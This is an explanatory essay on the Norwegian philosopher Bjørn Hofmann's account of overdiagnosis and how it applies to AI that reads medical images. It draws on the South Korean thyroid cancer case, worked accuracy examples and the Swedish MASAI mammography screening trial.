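# Bjørn Hofmann on artificial intelligence in medical imaging and the risk of overdiagnosis

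## Overdiagnosis and Hofmann's work on it before AI

Bjørn Hofmann is a Norwegian philosopher of medicine who has argued for more than a decade that better tests can harm people by finding disease that would never have troubled them. He now applies this argument to artificial intelligence that reads medical images, but he developed it in work on older technology such as ultrasound, CT scanners and blood tests. He is a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Gjøvik and belongs to the Centre for Medical Ethics at the University of Oslo. His Oslo staff page lists a master's degree in biomedical engineering and a doctorate in the philosophy of medicine. His 2002 doctoral thesis was about how technology shapes what counts as disease.

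Around 2014, Hofmann went to the Dartmouth Institute for Health Policy and Clinical Practice in New Hampshire on a Harkness Fellowship from the Commonwealth Fund, an American health foundation. H. Gilbert Welch, a professor there who had written extensively on overdiagnosis, became his co-author. Hofmann's interest in excessive testing began before Dartmouth. Exaly's *List of Publications by Year* (2024) includes his work on the overuse of radiology from 2008, 2009 and 2010.

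### What overdiagnosis is

Overdiagnosis is a correct diagnosis of a condition that would never have caused the person symptoms or death. For example, a scan might find a small tumour in a man of seventy, and a pathologist might confirm that it is cancer. Without treatment, the tumour would have caused no symptoms before he died of a stroke at ninety. Nobody made a mistake, but he became a cancer patient without any benefit. Doctors call such a tumour an indolent lesion, meaning that it meets the definition of disease but grows too slowly, if at all, to do harm.

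A false positive, unlike overdiagnosis, occurs when a test signals disease in a person who has none. Two figures describe how often a test errs. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. PHG Foundation's *My healthy future* (2023) explains that a test with 90% sensitivity finds nine out of ten people who have the disease, while a test with 90% specificity wrongly flags one in ten of those who don't. To calculate either figure, researchers compare the test's results with a reference standard (or "gold standard"), usually a pathologist's diagnosis.

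A follow-up biopsy will normally expose a false positive but not an overdiagnosis, because in an overdiagnosis the biopsy agrees with the scan. Hofmann pressed this point in *On the Social Construction of Overdiagnosis* (2017), a reply to the Dutch researchers van Dijk, Faber and colleagues. Their *Medicalisation and Overdiagnosis* (2016) had traced both phenomena to social norms, including the norms behind diagnostic cut-offs. Hofmann answered that moving a cut-off changes the balance between false positives and false negatives, which are both errors, whereas overdiagnosis concerns true results.

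Overtreatment is treatment that cannot help the person. It often follows from overdiagnosis but can happen without it. In *How to conduct research on overdiagnosis*, the Danish general practitioner and researcher Brodersen (2017) also counts as overtreatment any treatment that the best evidence shows to be useless, whatever the diagnosis. Medicalization means turning some part of ordinary life, such as sorrow, into a medical problem. In *Medicalization and overdiagnosis*, Hofmann (2016) writes that medicalization begins with something social or everyday, whereas overdiagnosis begins with a biological condition that doctors already regard as potentially harmful. Examples of such conditions are polyps in the bowel and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts of the breast. Some cases of both would never have become cancer.

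### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

The clearest real case comes from South Korea, where it became common to examine healthy people's necks with ultrasound. Ahn, Kim and Welch reported in *Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"* (2014) that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses in 2011 was 15 times that of 1993, while deaths from the disease had stayed level. A later study in the medical journal *The BMJ* found that diagnoses rose from 6.3 to 47.5 per 100,000 people between 1999 and 2009, mostly through the detection of small tumours, according to Medical Xpress' *Screening to blame for thyroid cancer 'epidemic' in South Korea* (2016). The yearly economic burden rose from $257 million in 2000 to $1,724 million in 2010.

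The inference to overdiagnosis runs like this. If the additional tumours had been deadly and screening had caught them in time, deaths should have fallen. If instead some new cause had been producing deadly tumours, deaths should have risen, unless treatment happened to improve by just enough to hide it. Neither happened. The likeliest explanation is that most of the additional tumours were never going to kill anyone. (Flat mortality can't rule out that a few of them would have caused symptoms short of death.)

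Most people who have thyroid surgery need replacement hormone for life. In *What overdiagnosis looks like*, the biostatistician Lumley (2014) quotes complication figures from Ahn, Kim and Welch. Among more than 15,000 Koreans who had the operation, 11% developed hypoparathyroidism, a failure of the glands that regulate calcium, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord. These figures matter because a rising count of diagnoses doesn't settle much on its own. The Australian ethicist Carter (2017) insists in *Overdiagnosis* that one also needs data on how the diagnoses helped and harmed people.

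Yet no surgeon in Seoul could have identified a particular patient as overdiagnosed. That would require knowing how the patient's life would have gone without the diagnosis, which nobody can observe once the tumour has been removed. Overdiagnosis is certain only when someone goes untreated and dies of something else before the tumour causes symptoms. Hofmann concludes that one would have to be a prophet to see overdiagnosis in the doctor's office, and that researchers can only measure it indirectly, in populations. Even population estimates are rough. Bulliard and Chiolero (2015), in *Screening and overdiagnosis*, write that overdiagnosis is difficult to quantify precisely and that it also occurs in screening programmes of proven value. Finding some overdiagnosis is therefore not enough reason to reject a test.

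Overdiagnosed patients and their doctors believe that the test saved the patient's life, so the people whom the test harmed most become its most grateful advocates. Hofmann calls this by its established name, the popularity paradox.

### How better tests feed themselves

In *Too much technology* (2015), an analysis in *The BMJ*, Hofmann made this gratitude part of a wider account of why medicine keeps testing more. He describes a loop that often starts with a technical improvement, such as an ultrasound machine with finer resolution. The finer picture sometimes only shows doctors what they already knew, but when it makes diagnosis more accurate, they look more closely, test more often and find milder cases. His example is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. After hospitals moved from an older radioactive scan to CT angiography, detection rose by 80% between 1998 and 2006. Such an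 increase looks like the discovery of a neglected problem, so doctors begin to treat people they would previously have left alone.

The misleading step comes next, when the results improve. Suppose 100 patients have a disease and 20 of them die. If a better scanner finds another 100 people whose disease is harmless, the death rate drops from 20% to 10%, though the same 20 people have died. Anyone who takes the lower rate as a success will want an even better scanner.

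Hofmann lists many other forces that push in the same direction. Hospitals buy machines because competitors have them, specialists gain prestige from them, and patients think a doctor who doesn't order a scan doesn't care. Newspapers report on angry patients who missed out on a test, while overdiagnosed patients are happy to have been "saved". He also thinks technology helps determine what counts as a disease. Cardiologists once recognised heart attacks mainly by the heart's electrical trace and now rely more on a protein in the blood. High blood pressure would matter little in medicine if nobody could measure or change it.

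Hofmann uses arithmetic to show that a much better test can give far less reliable positive results when doctors use it on healthier people. If a test has a sensitivity and specificity of 80% and half the people tested have the disease, 80% of positive results are correct. If both figures rise to 95% but only one person in 100 has the disease, only about 16% are correct. Among 10,000 people, the test would flag 95 of the 100 who have the disease. It would also flag 5% of the 9,900 who don't, which is 495, so only 95 of the 590 positive results would be correct.

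Strictly, that calculation is about false positives. Overdiagnosis is an additional harm, found among the 95 people whose results are technically correct, and no improvement in sensitivity or specificity will show which of them would have been fine without a diagnosis. Hofmann reasonably classes both harms as technology used beyond its benefit, but they need different remedies. A more specific test reduces false positives, whereas to reduce overdiagnosis, doctors would have to test fewer people or learn to tell which lesions matter.

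Hofmann recommends encouraging innovation but restraining its use. He argues that only technology with a demonstrated benefit should enter routine practice, and that regulators should examine devices as critically as drugs. The loop is an explanation he assembled from examples and did not test as a whole. The paper gives no way to estimate how much of the growth in testing the loop accounts for.

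### Four new tests, and three questions

Two years later, in *New diagnostic tests* (2017), Hofmann and Welch applied the argument to products that companies were then trying to sell. They searched a business database and picked four cases for their novelty, diversity and financial backing.

One was the "immunosignature", a blood test that uses the pattern of a person's antibodies to detect many diseases at once. Its developers reported 95% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 1–2%. Hofmann and Welch distrusted both numbers. The researchers had studied ten patients for each of twelve diseases and used university students as healthy controls. It is much easier to distinguish overt myeloma from overt lung cancer than to identify which apparently healthy people are about to fall ill. With small samples, an algorithm can also pick up noise instead of signal. Even a 1% false positive rate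 would be high for a product that the company wanted to use for continuous monitoring of healthy people, because one round of testing in a million of them would yield 10,000 false alarms.

The breath test for lung cancer had a worse record, with false positive rates in published studies ranging from 0 to 83%. The evidence on skin patches that track heart rate and breathing included a randomised trial of a related idea, in which monitoring a single measurement in patients with heart failure tripled their clinic visits and raised hospital admissions. Blood markers for Alzheimer's disease raised the problem of overdiagnosis most directly, because if a marker does appear ten years before the symptoms, many people who test positive will die of something else first.

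What should regulators ask for, then? Ideally, Hofmann and Welch write, approval would depend on randomised trials that show an improvement in an outcome patients care about. They immediately concede that such trials will rarely happen, since they need very large samples and long follow-up. As a fallback they want researchers independent of industry to ask three questions:

1. Does the test reliably predict a health event that matters to patients?
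2. Can an effective action lower that risk?
3. What happens to the people who do not benefit?

They think many tests fail at the second question. The third calls for routine surveillance, with an unusually high yield of diagnoses as a warning sign. This is a weaker safeguard than a trial, because a test would also have a high yield if it found a lot of dangerous disease that doctors had been missing. Surveillance of diagnoses can't distinguish that from overdiagnosis without some information about deaths or advanced illness.

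They also propose that the price of a test include the expected cost of follow-up, so that buyers see the cost of the whole sequence. If a $100 test leads to a $2,000 follow-up one time in ten, the seller should charge $300. But they put most of their hope in individual clinicians, whom they urge to avoid testing people at low risk, to ask beforehand what they would do differently after a result, and not to test if the answer is nothing.

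### What the word means

Alongside these papers for doctors, Hofmann wrote a series on the concept of overdiagnosis, for a practical reason. Researchers lacked a shared definition, and according to the summary in AHRQ Patient Safety Network's *Diagnosing overdiagnosis* (2014), in the first paper he blamed this for their inconsistent estimates of how much overdiagnosis there is.

In *The Overdiagnosis of What?* (2017), Hofmann made the more radical claim that overdiagnosed conditions are not diseases but signs that doctors have labelled as disease without verifying the link to harm. On this view, looking for polyps should not be called "cancer screening". The claim can be reconciled with his insistence that overdiagnosis involves true positives if the test correctly detects the polyp but the doctor goes beyond the evidence in treating it as cancer.

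*Back to basics* (2019) gives Hofmann's fullest account of overdiagnosis, which he attributes to two kinds of uncertainty about the future. He uses "development uncertainty" for cases where a doctor finds an indicator, such as a risk factor or a precursor, without knowing whether it will develop into disease. He uses "progression uncertainty" for cases where the reference standard confirms disease but nobody knows whether the patient will ever suffer from it. His example of the second kind is localized, low-grade prostate cancer, which has about an 18% chance of progressing to manifest disease or suffering over 20 years or more.

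So the gold standard is impure. Medicine would need a "diamond standard", a test that identifies manifest disease or suffering itself, but it doesn't have one. Any test that researchers score against pathology has the same limitation, however high its score.

Hofmann sees three ways to clarify the terms. Doctors could reserve "diagnosis" for conditions tied to manifest disease and suffering, and call everything else an indicator. They could keep diagnosing as they do now and accept that having a diagnosis doesn't mean having a disease. Or they could keep diagnosis and disease together and accept that some diseases never hurt anyone. He favours the first, but admits that much of what doctors now call diagnosis would then count as overdiagnosis. He also admits that new vocabulary wouldn't solve the harder problem of telling the man with the prostate tumour what his chances are.

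The 2019 account has a drawback that Hofmann doesn't dwell on. Overdiagnosis is usually defined by what would have happened to the person, but he defines it by what the doctor could justifiably claim at the time, and calls a diagnosis unwarranted when the outcome was unknowable. Taken literally, this includes a man whose low-grade tumour later harms him. Hofmann also says that dying in a car crash before the disease shows itself does not make the earlier diagnosis an overdiagnosis. Yet two years before, he and Welch had warned about Alzheimer's markers because many people would die of other causes first. Epidemiologists would therefore count different people as overdiagnosed depending on whether they followed the 2017 or the 2019 paper.

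### The dispute over measurement

In 2021 Hofmann, Lynette Reid, Stacy Carter and Wendy Rogers, who had each defined overdiagnosis differently, published a model meant to explain why agreement is so hard. It distinguishes the perspectives of the person, the professional and the population, each of which depends on the others. For example, a woman deciding about screening hears an estimate that comes from population data and depends on where professionals have drawn the boundary of disease. Professionals draw that boundary in light of what individuals suffer and how populations fare after treatment. The four want the estimates and disease definitions to reflect what a person facing the choice needs to know.

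Gram, Brodersen and colleagues (2021), a Danish group, objected in *Re*, a letter to the journal. They took the four to be defining overdiagnosis as diagnosis that does more harm than good. They argued that overdiagnosis has no clinical benefit by definition, so there is nothing to weigh against the harm, and that including benefits makes the concept needlessly complicated and harder to measure. They prefer to work with two phenomena. "Overdetection" means labelling a condition that would have caused no harm if left undiscovered, and "overdefinition" means widening the criteria for disease, or medicalising ordinary experience, without evidence that this improves outcomes.

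In *Authors' reply to Grundtvig Gram et al*, Hofmann, Reid and colleagues (2021) replied that they had only given an account of whose perspectives count, and had not proposed a definition of overdiagnosis or a way of measuring it. They also argued that measuring overdiagnosis requires value judgments. Epidemiologists can measure the share of tumours that don't progress, but someone must still decide how much non-progression makes a diagnosis an overdiagnosis. They added that the Danish definition itself takes benefits into account, since widening a disease category is overdefinition only when there is no evidence of improved outcomes.

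That last point holds, but only against overdefinition. The Danish account of overdetection, which is the part that applies to a small tumour on a scan, does not mention benefit. Hofmann's side is probably right that values enter there too, through the decision about what counts as harm. But the reply offers no procedure that an epidemiologist could use. It cites research on patient-centred outcomes as evidence that standardised measures can include people's experience, but does not develop such measures.

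### Scans that change nothing

Hofmann's studies of radiology approach excess through the decision to order a scan. Low-value imaging means scans that bring the patient little or no benefit, usually because they do not change treatment. Such a scan need not lead to overdiagnosis, but it is another chance for something to be found by accident. In *Too much technology*, Hofmann describes how one incidental finding leads to follow-up that produces others.

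Hofmann's research record in Exaly includes a 2009 survey that asked radiologists why unnecessary examinations were increasing and a 2018 study of what helps or hinders general practitioners and radiologists in following imaging guidelines. Two further papers map how imaging use varies across Norway, one for muscle and skeletal diseases (2019) and one for outpatient scans in general (2022, with data from 2019). Such maps are useful because nobody can identify the needless case in advance. If two districts have similar patients and one scans far more, either that district is doing unnecessary scans or the other is doing too few. Finding out which requires checking whether patients in the district that scans more are any better off.

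## How the argument extends to AI, 2019 to 2026

Hofmann brought AI into his argument about overdiagnosis gradually. In 2019 he listed it among other new technologies, and by 2025 he was devoting a whole article to it. None of his texts described below is specifically about AI and overdiagnosis in medical imaging, so readers have to assemble his argument from several. Some of its steps are Hofmann's own, some follow from what he wrote about older tests, and one is closer to other authors' work.

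### More signs to detect

In *Expanding disease and undermining the ethos of medicine* (2019), Hofmann describes six ways in which medicine widens what it counts as disease. The most relevant here is the growth of knowledge. As researchers learn more about precursors and risk factors, doctors look harder and find more cases. More precise tests have the same effect and also tempt doctors to lower the threshold at which they call a result abnormal. This reinforces the loop he described in *Too much technology*, in which finding milder cases improves outcomes and so encourages more testing.

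AI comes up once. Other authors had proposed guidelines for deciding when to widen the definition of a disease. Hofmann thought it an open question whether such guidelines could handle the large number of new biomarkers (measurable signs in the body, such as a protein in the blood) that he expected from AI, Big Data, heavy investment and "omics", the mass measurement of genes, proteins and other molecules.

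Hofmann's rule is that medicine should expand its definition of disease only where someone has shown a clear link to human suffering. A treatment need not exist yet, so a newly discovered infection could qualify. Applied to image-reading software, the rule would mean that a faint pattern the program detects reliably does not count as disease until researchers have linked it to suffering.

In *Managing the moral expansion of medicine* (2022), Hofmann again lists AI among the sources of new indicators. He adds that medicine is better at detecting than at predicting, which is why more indicators might be a problem. Doctors can find many more precursors than before without knowing which will develop into anything the patient would feel. They also tend to assume that they must act on any condition they discover. His example of the resulting overdiagnosis is DCIS.

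In these passages, AI only adds to the number of things doctors can detect. But people also build AI to predict, which is the skill Hofmann finds lacking. If AI predicted well, it would help with the problem of overdiagnosis he describes.

Hofmann has also described the problem as one of timing. A diagnosis comes too early if it can't lead to anything helpful, and too late if the best treatment no longer works. AI may make late diagnoses rarer and premature ones more common. He distinguishes between these errors because the doctor and patient can still wait before treating after an early diagnosis, but nobody can recover the time lost to a late one. This is a concession to people who want to find disease as soon as possible.

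Hofmann's 2025 essay *Medisinens manglende moderasjon* ("Medicine's lack of moderation") is a general criticism of medical excess, and he notes in it that he observes medicine from outside. Two of its ideas apply easily to AI. One is that sensitive tests lower the thresholds for detecting disease. The other is what he calls the imperative of possibility, the belief that medicine should offer whatever it can do. Image-reading software often gives each suspicious area a score and marks the areas that score above a threshold someone has chosen. A hospital could therefore raise the threshold so that the software marks fewer areas.

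In *Addressing the overuse-underuse paradox in healthcare* (2025), Hofmann returns to the loop and warns that its only result may be more overdiagnosis and overtreatment. He rejects the idea that overuse is simply an unavoidable result of imperfect tests. He argues that tests have become much more accurate, so overuse should have shrunk if imperfection were to blame. The argument is suggestive, but it doesn't show that accuracy causes overuse, and he lists many other causes himself, including payment systems that reward activity, doctors' fear of missing something, and patients' expectations.

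### Biased systems and new definitions of disease

Hofmann's fullest discussion of AI is *Biases in AI* (2025), a review that draws on about 170 references. He sorts the biases of medical AI into three types:

- Input bias lies in the training data, which may be incomplete or wrong, or may represent some groups badly. Researchers can look for it by analysing the data.
- System bias comes from design and development, for example from how developers clean the data, treat outliers or validate the algorithm. Researchers can look for it in records of that process.
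- Application bias arises when people use the system, for example when they trust it too much. Researchers can identify it by comparing outcomes.

He accepts that developers can reduce many of these biases but argues that they can't yet eliminate them all, partly because some are unknown. He therefore wants hospitals to be open about the biases that remain.

Hofmann does not mention overdiagnosis in the running text, but he does mention underdiagnosis, citing research on algorithms that miss disease in the chest X-rays of underserved patients. Overdiagnosis does not fit easily into his scheme. If a pathologist finds cancer and the developers label the mammogram "cancer", the label is correct. A data set could be complete, accurate and balanced between groups and still contain no information about which cancers would have harmed the patient.

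The usual checks for bias would not reveal the problem either. Hofmann lists one called "equalized odds", which compares a system's error rates across groups of patients. Researchers count those errors against the same labels, so a system could pass this check while overdiagnosing every group equally.

Hofmann comes closest to addressing the problem when he discusses vague concepts. Researchers can define pain, suffering and dysfunction in several ways, and each definition will skew the system's output. He recommends outcome measures that relate directly to what people experience.

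He also claims that a system built to detect a condition can come to define it. His example is Alzheimer's disease, where algorithms that rely on biomarkers may change how doctors and patients think about failing memory. To take an invented example from imaging, suppose a program marks lung nodules so small that radiologists never used to report them. Doctors start following them up, a committee writes them into a guideline, and hospitals label later scans accordingly. The developers then train the next version on these labels, and it scores well at finding a condition that doctors rarely diagnosed before the first version.

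"Bias" is a slightly odd name for this, because an unbiased program could have the same effect. The effect is also not always bad. The blood protein that cardiologists now use to recognise heart attacks changed the definition of a heart attack too. Under Hofmann's 2019 rule, a new definition should be judged by whether it picks out people who suffer, or will suffer, from the condition.

Hofmann worries that the people who read scans may rely too much on AI. In *Biases in AI* he cites research in which radiologists relied too much on advice when they assessed chest X-rays. He goes further in *Menneske mot maskin* ("Man against machine"), an October 2026 essay for Forskersonen, a Norwegian website for researchers' opinion pieces. He writes there that doctors have handed so much of cancer diagnosis to algorithms that their own skills have suffered.

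Loss of skill is a different harm from overdiagnosis. It could make overdiagnosis worse if radiologists became less willing to dismiss a mark on the screen as trivial, but that is a guess that would need testing.

### The steps from detection to harm

Put together, the argument about AI and imaging runs as follows:

1. Software finds smaller and earlier signs of disease.
2. Developers train it on labels that do not separate harmful from indolent disease.
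3. Cheaper reading leads doctors to order more scans.
4. Doctors treat what they find.

Hofmann's claim about smaller and earlier signs is about accurate tests in general. Whether it holds for a particular program is an empirical question, since some software might mostly help radiologists find the same lesions faster.

The point about labels follows from his work on the concept of overdiagnosis, where he argued that even the pathologist's diagnosis is an impure gold standard. In the texts described here, he did not apply this to the training of image-reading software, but the application is straightforward. Developers count it as a success when the program marks an indolent tumour and as a miss when it does not. Nothing in the training rewards the program for leaving harmless cancers unmarked.

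Of the ideas in this argument, the claim that faster reading leads to more scans comes least directly from Hofmann. He does cite Roemer's law, "A built bed is a filled bed", which means that people use whatever capacity a health service has. He also explains why radiology departments rarely refuse a request. A doctor refers a patient without a good medical reason, partly to keep the patient happy, and hopes that the radiologist will say no. The radiologist can see that the scan is inappropriate but doesn't know the patient, and refusing would bring more responsibility and less income, so the patient gets the scan. If AI saved most of the reading time, the radiologist would have one less reason to refuse.

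*Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* (2026), by other authors, warns that AI may spread low-value imaging through "opportunistic imaging", in which software searches a scan taken for one reason for signs of other diseases. Its main concern is false positives among people at low risk. Opportunistic imaging initially produces more findings from scans patients are already having, but following up those findings requires additional scans.

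Cheaper reading of scans might also do a lot of good. Hofmann describes a "paradox" in which health services provide too much care that doesn't help and too little that does, and he uses radiology as his case study. He cites an estimate that low-value imaging costs between $66 billion and $166 billion worldwide, while patients who need a scan wait for one. If hospitals used the time saved by AI to shorten those queues, this part of the argument would support using the software.

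Hofmann clearly makes the last step of the argument, from finding to treatment, himself. In *Impossible to know in advance* (2024), he argues against ordering scans "just in case". "You will always find something if you look", he writes, and the question is what the finding means. Incidental findings that are correct but would never have caused symptoms can lead to overdiagnosis and then overtreatment. Doctors can spare the patient an unnecessary operation by monitoring a lesion instead of removing it, but the patient still has to live with the diagnosis, the check-ups and the worry.

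### A worked example

An invented example shows why good accuracy figures don't rule out overdiagnosis. Suppose 10,000 people are screened, of whom 50 have a cancer that will harm them and 30 have an indolent one. Without AI, radiologists find 40 of the harmful cancers and 12 of the indolent ones. With AI, they find 43 and 21. Either way, 200 people get a false positive.

A pathologist would call all 80 tumours cancer. Against that reference standard, the radiologists' sensitivity rises from 65% (52 of 80) to 80% (64 of 80). Positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, rises from 20.6% (52 of 252) to 24.2% (64 of 264). Specificity stays the same. A developer could truthfully report that the software finds more cancer without raising more false alarms, even though nine of the 12 additional people diagnosed with cancer are overdiagnosed.

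The last column of the table shows the hypothetical case in which the proportions are reversed, with nine of the 12 additional cancers harmful and three indolent.

| | Without AI | With AI, additional cancers mostly indolent | With AI, additional cancers mostly harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful cancers found (of 50) | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| Indolent cancers found (of 30) | 12 | 21 | 15 |
| False positives | 200 | 200 | 200 |
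| Sensitivity against pathology | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 20.6% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Overdiagnosed share of cancer diagnoses | 23% | 33% | 23% |

The two programs have identical accuracy figures, but one misses seven harmful cancers and the other misses one. Comparing their results with the pathologist's diagnoses would not show which was which. This is the best reason for Hofmann's demand that researchers judge tests by patient outcomes.

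The example doesn't show that hospitals should reject the first program. In *Medisinsk overaktivitet* (2025) ("Medical overactivity"), Hofmann accepts that most screening programmes cause some overdiagnosis and that anyone who wants the benefit has to tolerate this harm. He objects when the total harm exceeds the benefit, and is especially critical when nobody has told the people who bear the harm about it. He notes that for a long time Norway's mammography programme didn't inform women about overdiagnosis.

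Finding three more harmful cancers might be worth nine overdiagnoses, depending on whether earlier diagnosis changes the outcome for the three women and on what treatment does to the nine. If two of the three would have done equally well with a later diagnosis, the program has helped one woman and overdiagnosed nine.

### What would defeat the argument

In *Biases in AI*, Hofmann disclaims "AI exceptionalism" and says that many other technologies raise the same kinds of problem. He gives AI particular attention because of the hype around it and because health services are adopting it widely and, in part, uncritically.

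This lets him draw on the history of older technology, but that history fits AI only in part. In South Korea, the thyroid cancer "epidemic" came from using ultrasound to screen healthy people who previously wouldn't have been examined. Software that reads mammograms in an existing screening programme doesn't change who gets a mammogram. The Korean case is therefore evidence about what happens when doctors scan more people, but provides little evidence about the effect of a second look at the same images. CT angiography gave doctors a sharper picture of the lungs, whereas image-reading software usually works on a picture the radiologist already has.

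The argument fails for a particular program if the additional cancers it finds are mostly harmful ones that doctors catch in time to help. Arithmetic alone can't establish whether they are, but there is some reason to doubt it, because a slow-growing tumour stays visible for years and gives any screening method many chances to find it, while a fast-growing one can appear and cause symptoms between two rounds. However, a radiologist may also overlook the faint early traces of an aggressive cancer, and a program that caught those would have results much closer to the last column of the table.

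The argument would also fail if software learned to distinguish harmful disease from indolent disease. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, discuss AI as a possible way to reduce excessive detection. They point out that more sensitive imaging often produces more false positives, which lead to unnecessary scans and biopsies that seldom find anything. A more specific program could reduce these false positives and the follow-up they cause without being any better at recognising a true cancer that will never cause harm.

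To learn which lesions will cause harm, the program would need to be trained on whether each lesion later harmed the person, instead of on what the pathologist called it. *Biases in AI* contains an encouraging precedent for such a change. A commercial algorithm for selecting patients with complex health needs was racially biased, and Hofmann cites a report that changing its central variable cut the bias by 84%.

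Such labels are hard to get because doctors treat most of the cancers they find. Researchers could study patients who chose monitoring, or old scans on which a radiologist missed a lesion, but neither group is typical. Patients who choose monitoring tend to have tumours that already look mild, and the missed lesions were hard to see.

Even with good labels, the software would produce only a probability, though that could still be very useful. In Hofmann's example of low-grade prostate cancer, about 18% of cases progress over 20 years or more. If software could split those patients into men with a 2% risk and men with a 60% risk, the men at 2% would have a good reason to decline treatment, and Hofmann's argument would be much weaker for that disease.

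## The demand for patient outcomes and what trials of AI have measured

As long as software can't tell harmful disease from indolent disease, the only way to find out whether it helps people is to follow what happens to them. Hofmann asks for this in *Biases in AI*, although as a remedy for bias rather than overdiagnosis. He wants health services to ensure that the benefits of AI outweigh its harms and to provide as much knowledge as possible about both. He also recommends comparing outcomes where a system is in use, and measuring them by people's pain, dysfunction, suffering or wellbeing.

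The last demand matters most because, without it, a hospital could count the cancers it found before and after buying a program and call that a comparison of outcomes. Hofmann doesn't say what kind of study would be good enough, how long it should run, or how much benefit would justify a given harm. In 2017 he and Welch preferred randomised trials but doubted that many would take place. *Biases in AI* states that many biases only become apparent after long use, which is a reason not to stop at one trial.

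### From a sharp image to a healthier patient

The American researchers Dennis Fryback and John Thornbury described the distance between a good test and a better life in *The Efficacy of Diagnostic Imaging* (1991). They sorted the evidence for an imaging method into six levels:

1. Technical quality: whether the image is sharp enough to use.
2. Diagnostic accuracy: how often the reading is right, as measured by sensitivity and specificity.
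3. Diagnostic thinking: whether the result changes what the doctor believes is wrong.
4. Treatment: whether it changes what the doctor does.
5. Patient outcome: whether patients live longer or better.
6. Benefit to society: whether the gain is worth the cost to everyone.

A method usually has to succeed at the lower levels to succeed at the higher ones, but success at the lower levels doesn't guarantee it. An overdiagnosed woman counts as a success at the first four levels because her mammogram is sharp, the pathologist confirms the cancer, her doctor changes the diagnosis and a surgeon operates. Researchers could discover only at the fifth level that women like her are no better off.

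Hofmann does not mention the scale in *Biases in AI*. What he asks for nevertheless belongs mainly on the fifth level.

### Computer-aided detection, 1998 to 2018

In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection, an earlier generation of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. By 2016, more than 92% of American imaging facilities were using it. The physicians Joann Elmore and Christoph Lee recounted this history in an editorial covered by Imaging Technology News' *‘Unabated’ adoption of technology could lead to over-treatment, excessive costs* (2022). They wrote that the software had not made mammography more accurate and had led to more false positives and to overdiagnosis of DCIS. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, stopped paying for the software in 2018, when it was adding more than $400 million a year in unnecessary costs.

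Fenton and colleagues compared cancer detection before and after facilities adopted the software. Detection of in situ cancers (those that have not spread into surrounding tissue, mostly DCIS) rose by 34%, from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, though the rise could have been due to chance (p=0.09). Detection of invasive cancer did not rise. Someone worried about overdiagnosis would predict this pattern. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite this result and suggest that newer AI might also be oversensitive to calcifications, specks of calcium that are a typical sign of in situ cancer.

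Elmore and Lee wanted Medicare to pay for AI only if it improved patient outcomes, and not for technical performance "in artificial settings". This is close to Hofmann's demand, but applied to payment.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on newer software comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in south-west Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women attending routine screening to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination, as is standard in Europe.

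In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 and above, could switch on marks around suspicious areas after reading the images without them. The trial's instructions were to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

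The trial gave nobody an additional screening mammogram, so it tested a second look at the same images and did not test whether cheaper reading leads to more scans. Transpara's developers had labelled cancers in their training data using biopsies, which don't distinguish indolent cancers from harmful ones.

Lång and colleagues published the first results in 2023, as a safety check on the first 80,033 women. They wanted to know whether radiologists would miss cancers if most mammograms had one reader instead of two. Radiologists using AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 in the control group, with 44% fewer readings. They also found more in situ cancers, 60 against 38, which Lång and colleagues acknowledged could be a sign of overdiagnosis.

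Two later papers reported results for the whole trial. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) described the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a result that was judged normal.

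| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Invasive | 270 | 217 |
| In situ | 68 | 45 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
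| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

This is an impressive result for accuracy, far better than computer-aided detection ever achieved. The AI group had 76 more detected cancers and only seven more false positives, with a little over half the reading work.

With AI-supported screening, detection of in situ cancers rose by 58% in the 2023 analysis and 51% in the complete trial. Detection of invasive cancers rose less, by 24%. Counting only DCIS, the final figures were 64 cases with AI and 43 without, an increase of about half. The Lown Institute's *How AI-powered cancer screening could impact overuse* overstates the 2023 result, reporting that AI-supported screening detected nearly double the number of DCIS cases. The numbers are small enough that the true increase for in situ cancers could be anywhere from 3% to 119%, so the trial doesn't rule out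 a doubling.

Pathologists grade DCIS by how abnormal the cell nuclei look, and low-grade DCIS is the least likely to become invasive. Each group had three low-grade cases. The AI group had nine more intermediate-grade cases and 12 more high-grade cases than the other group. Hernström and colleagues consider the high-grade cases worth finding early and concede that the intermediate-grade ones might add to overdiagnosis.

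The results are less informative about overdiagnosis of invasive cancer, though there is some reason for concern there too. Of the 53 additional invasive cancers, 33 were grade I cancers, which usually grow slowly. But the AI group had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the control group. Most of the additional small tumours were also 11 to 20 millimetres across, so they were not tiny.

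The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* is more confident. Most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and the paper takes this as a sign of real benefit "rather than overdiagnosis". That conclusion is premature, because the description fits both dangerous cancers caught early and indolent ones.

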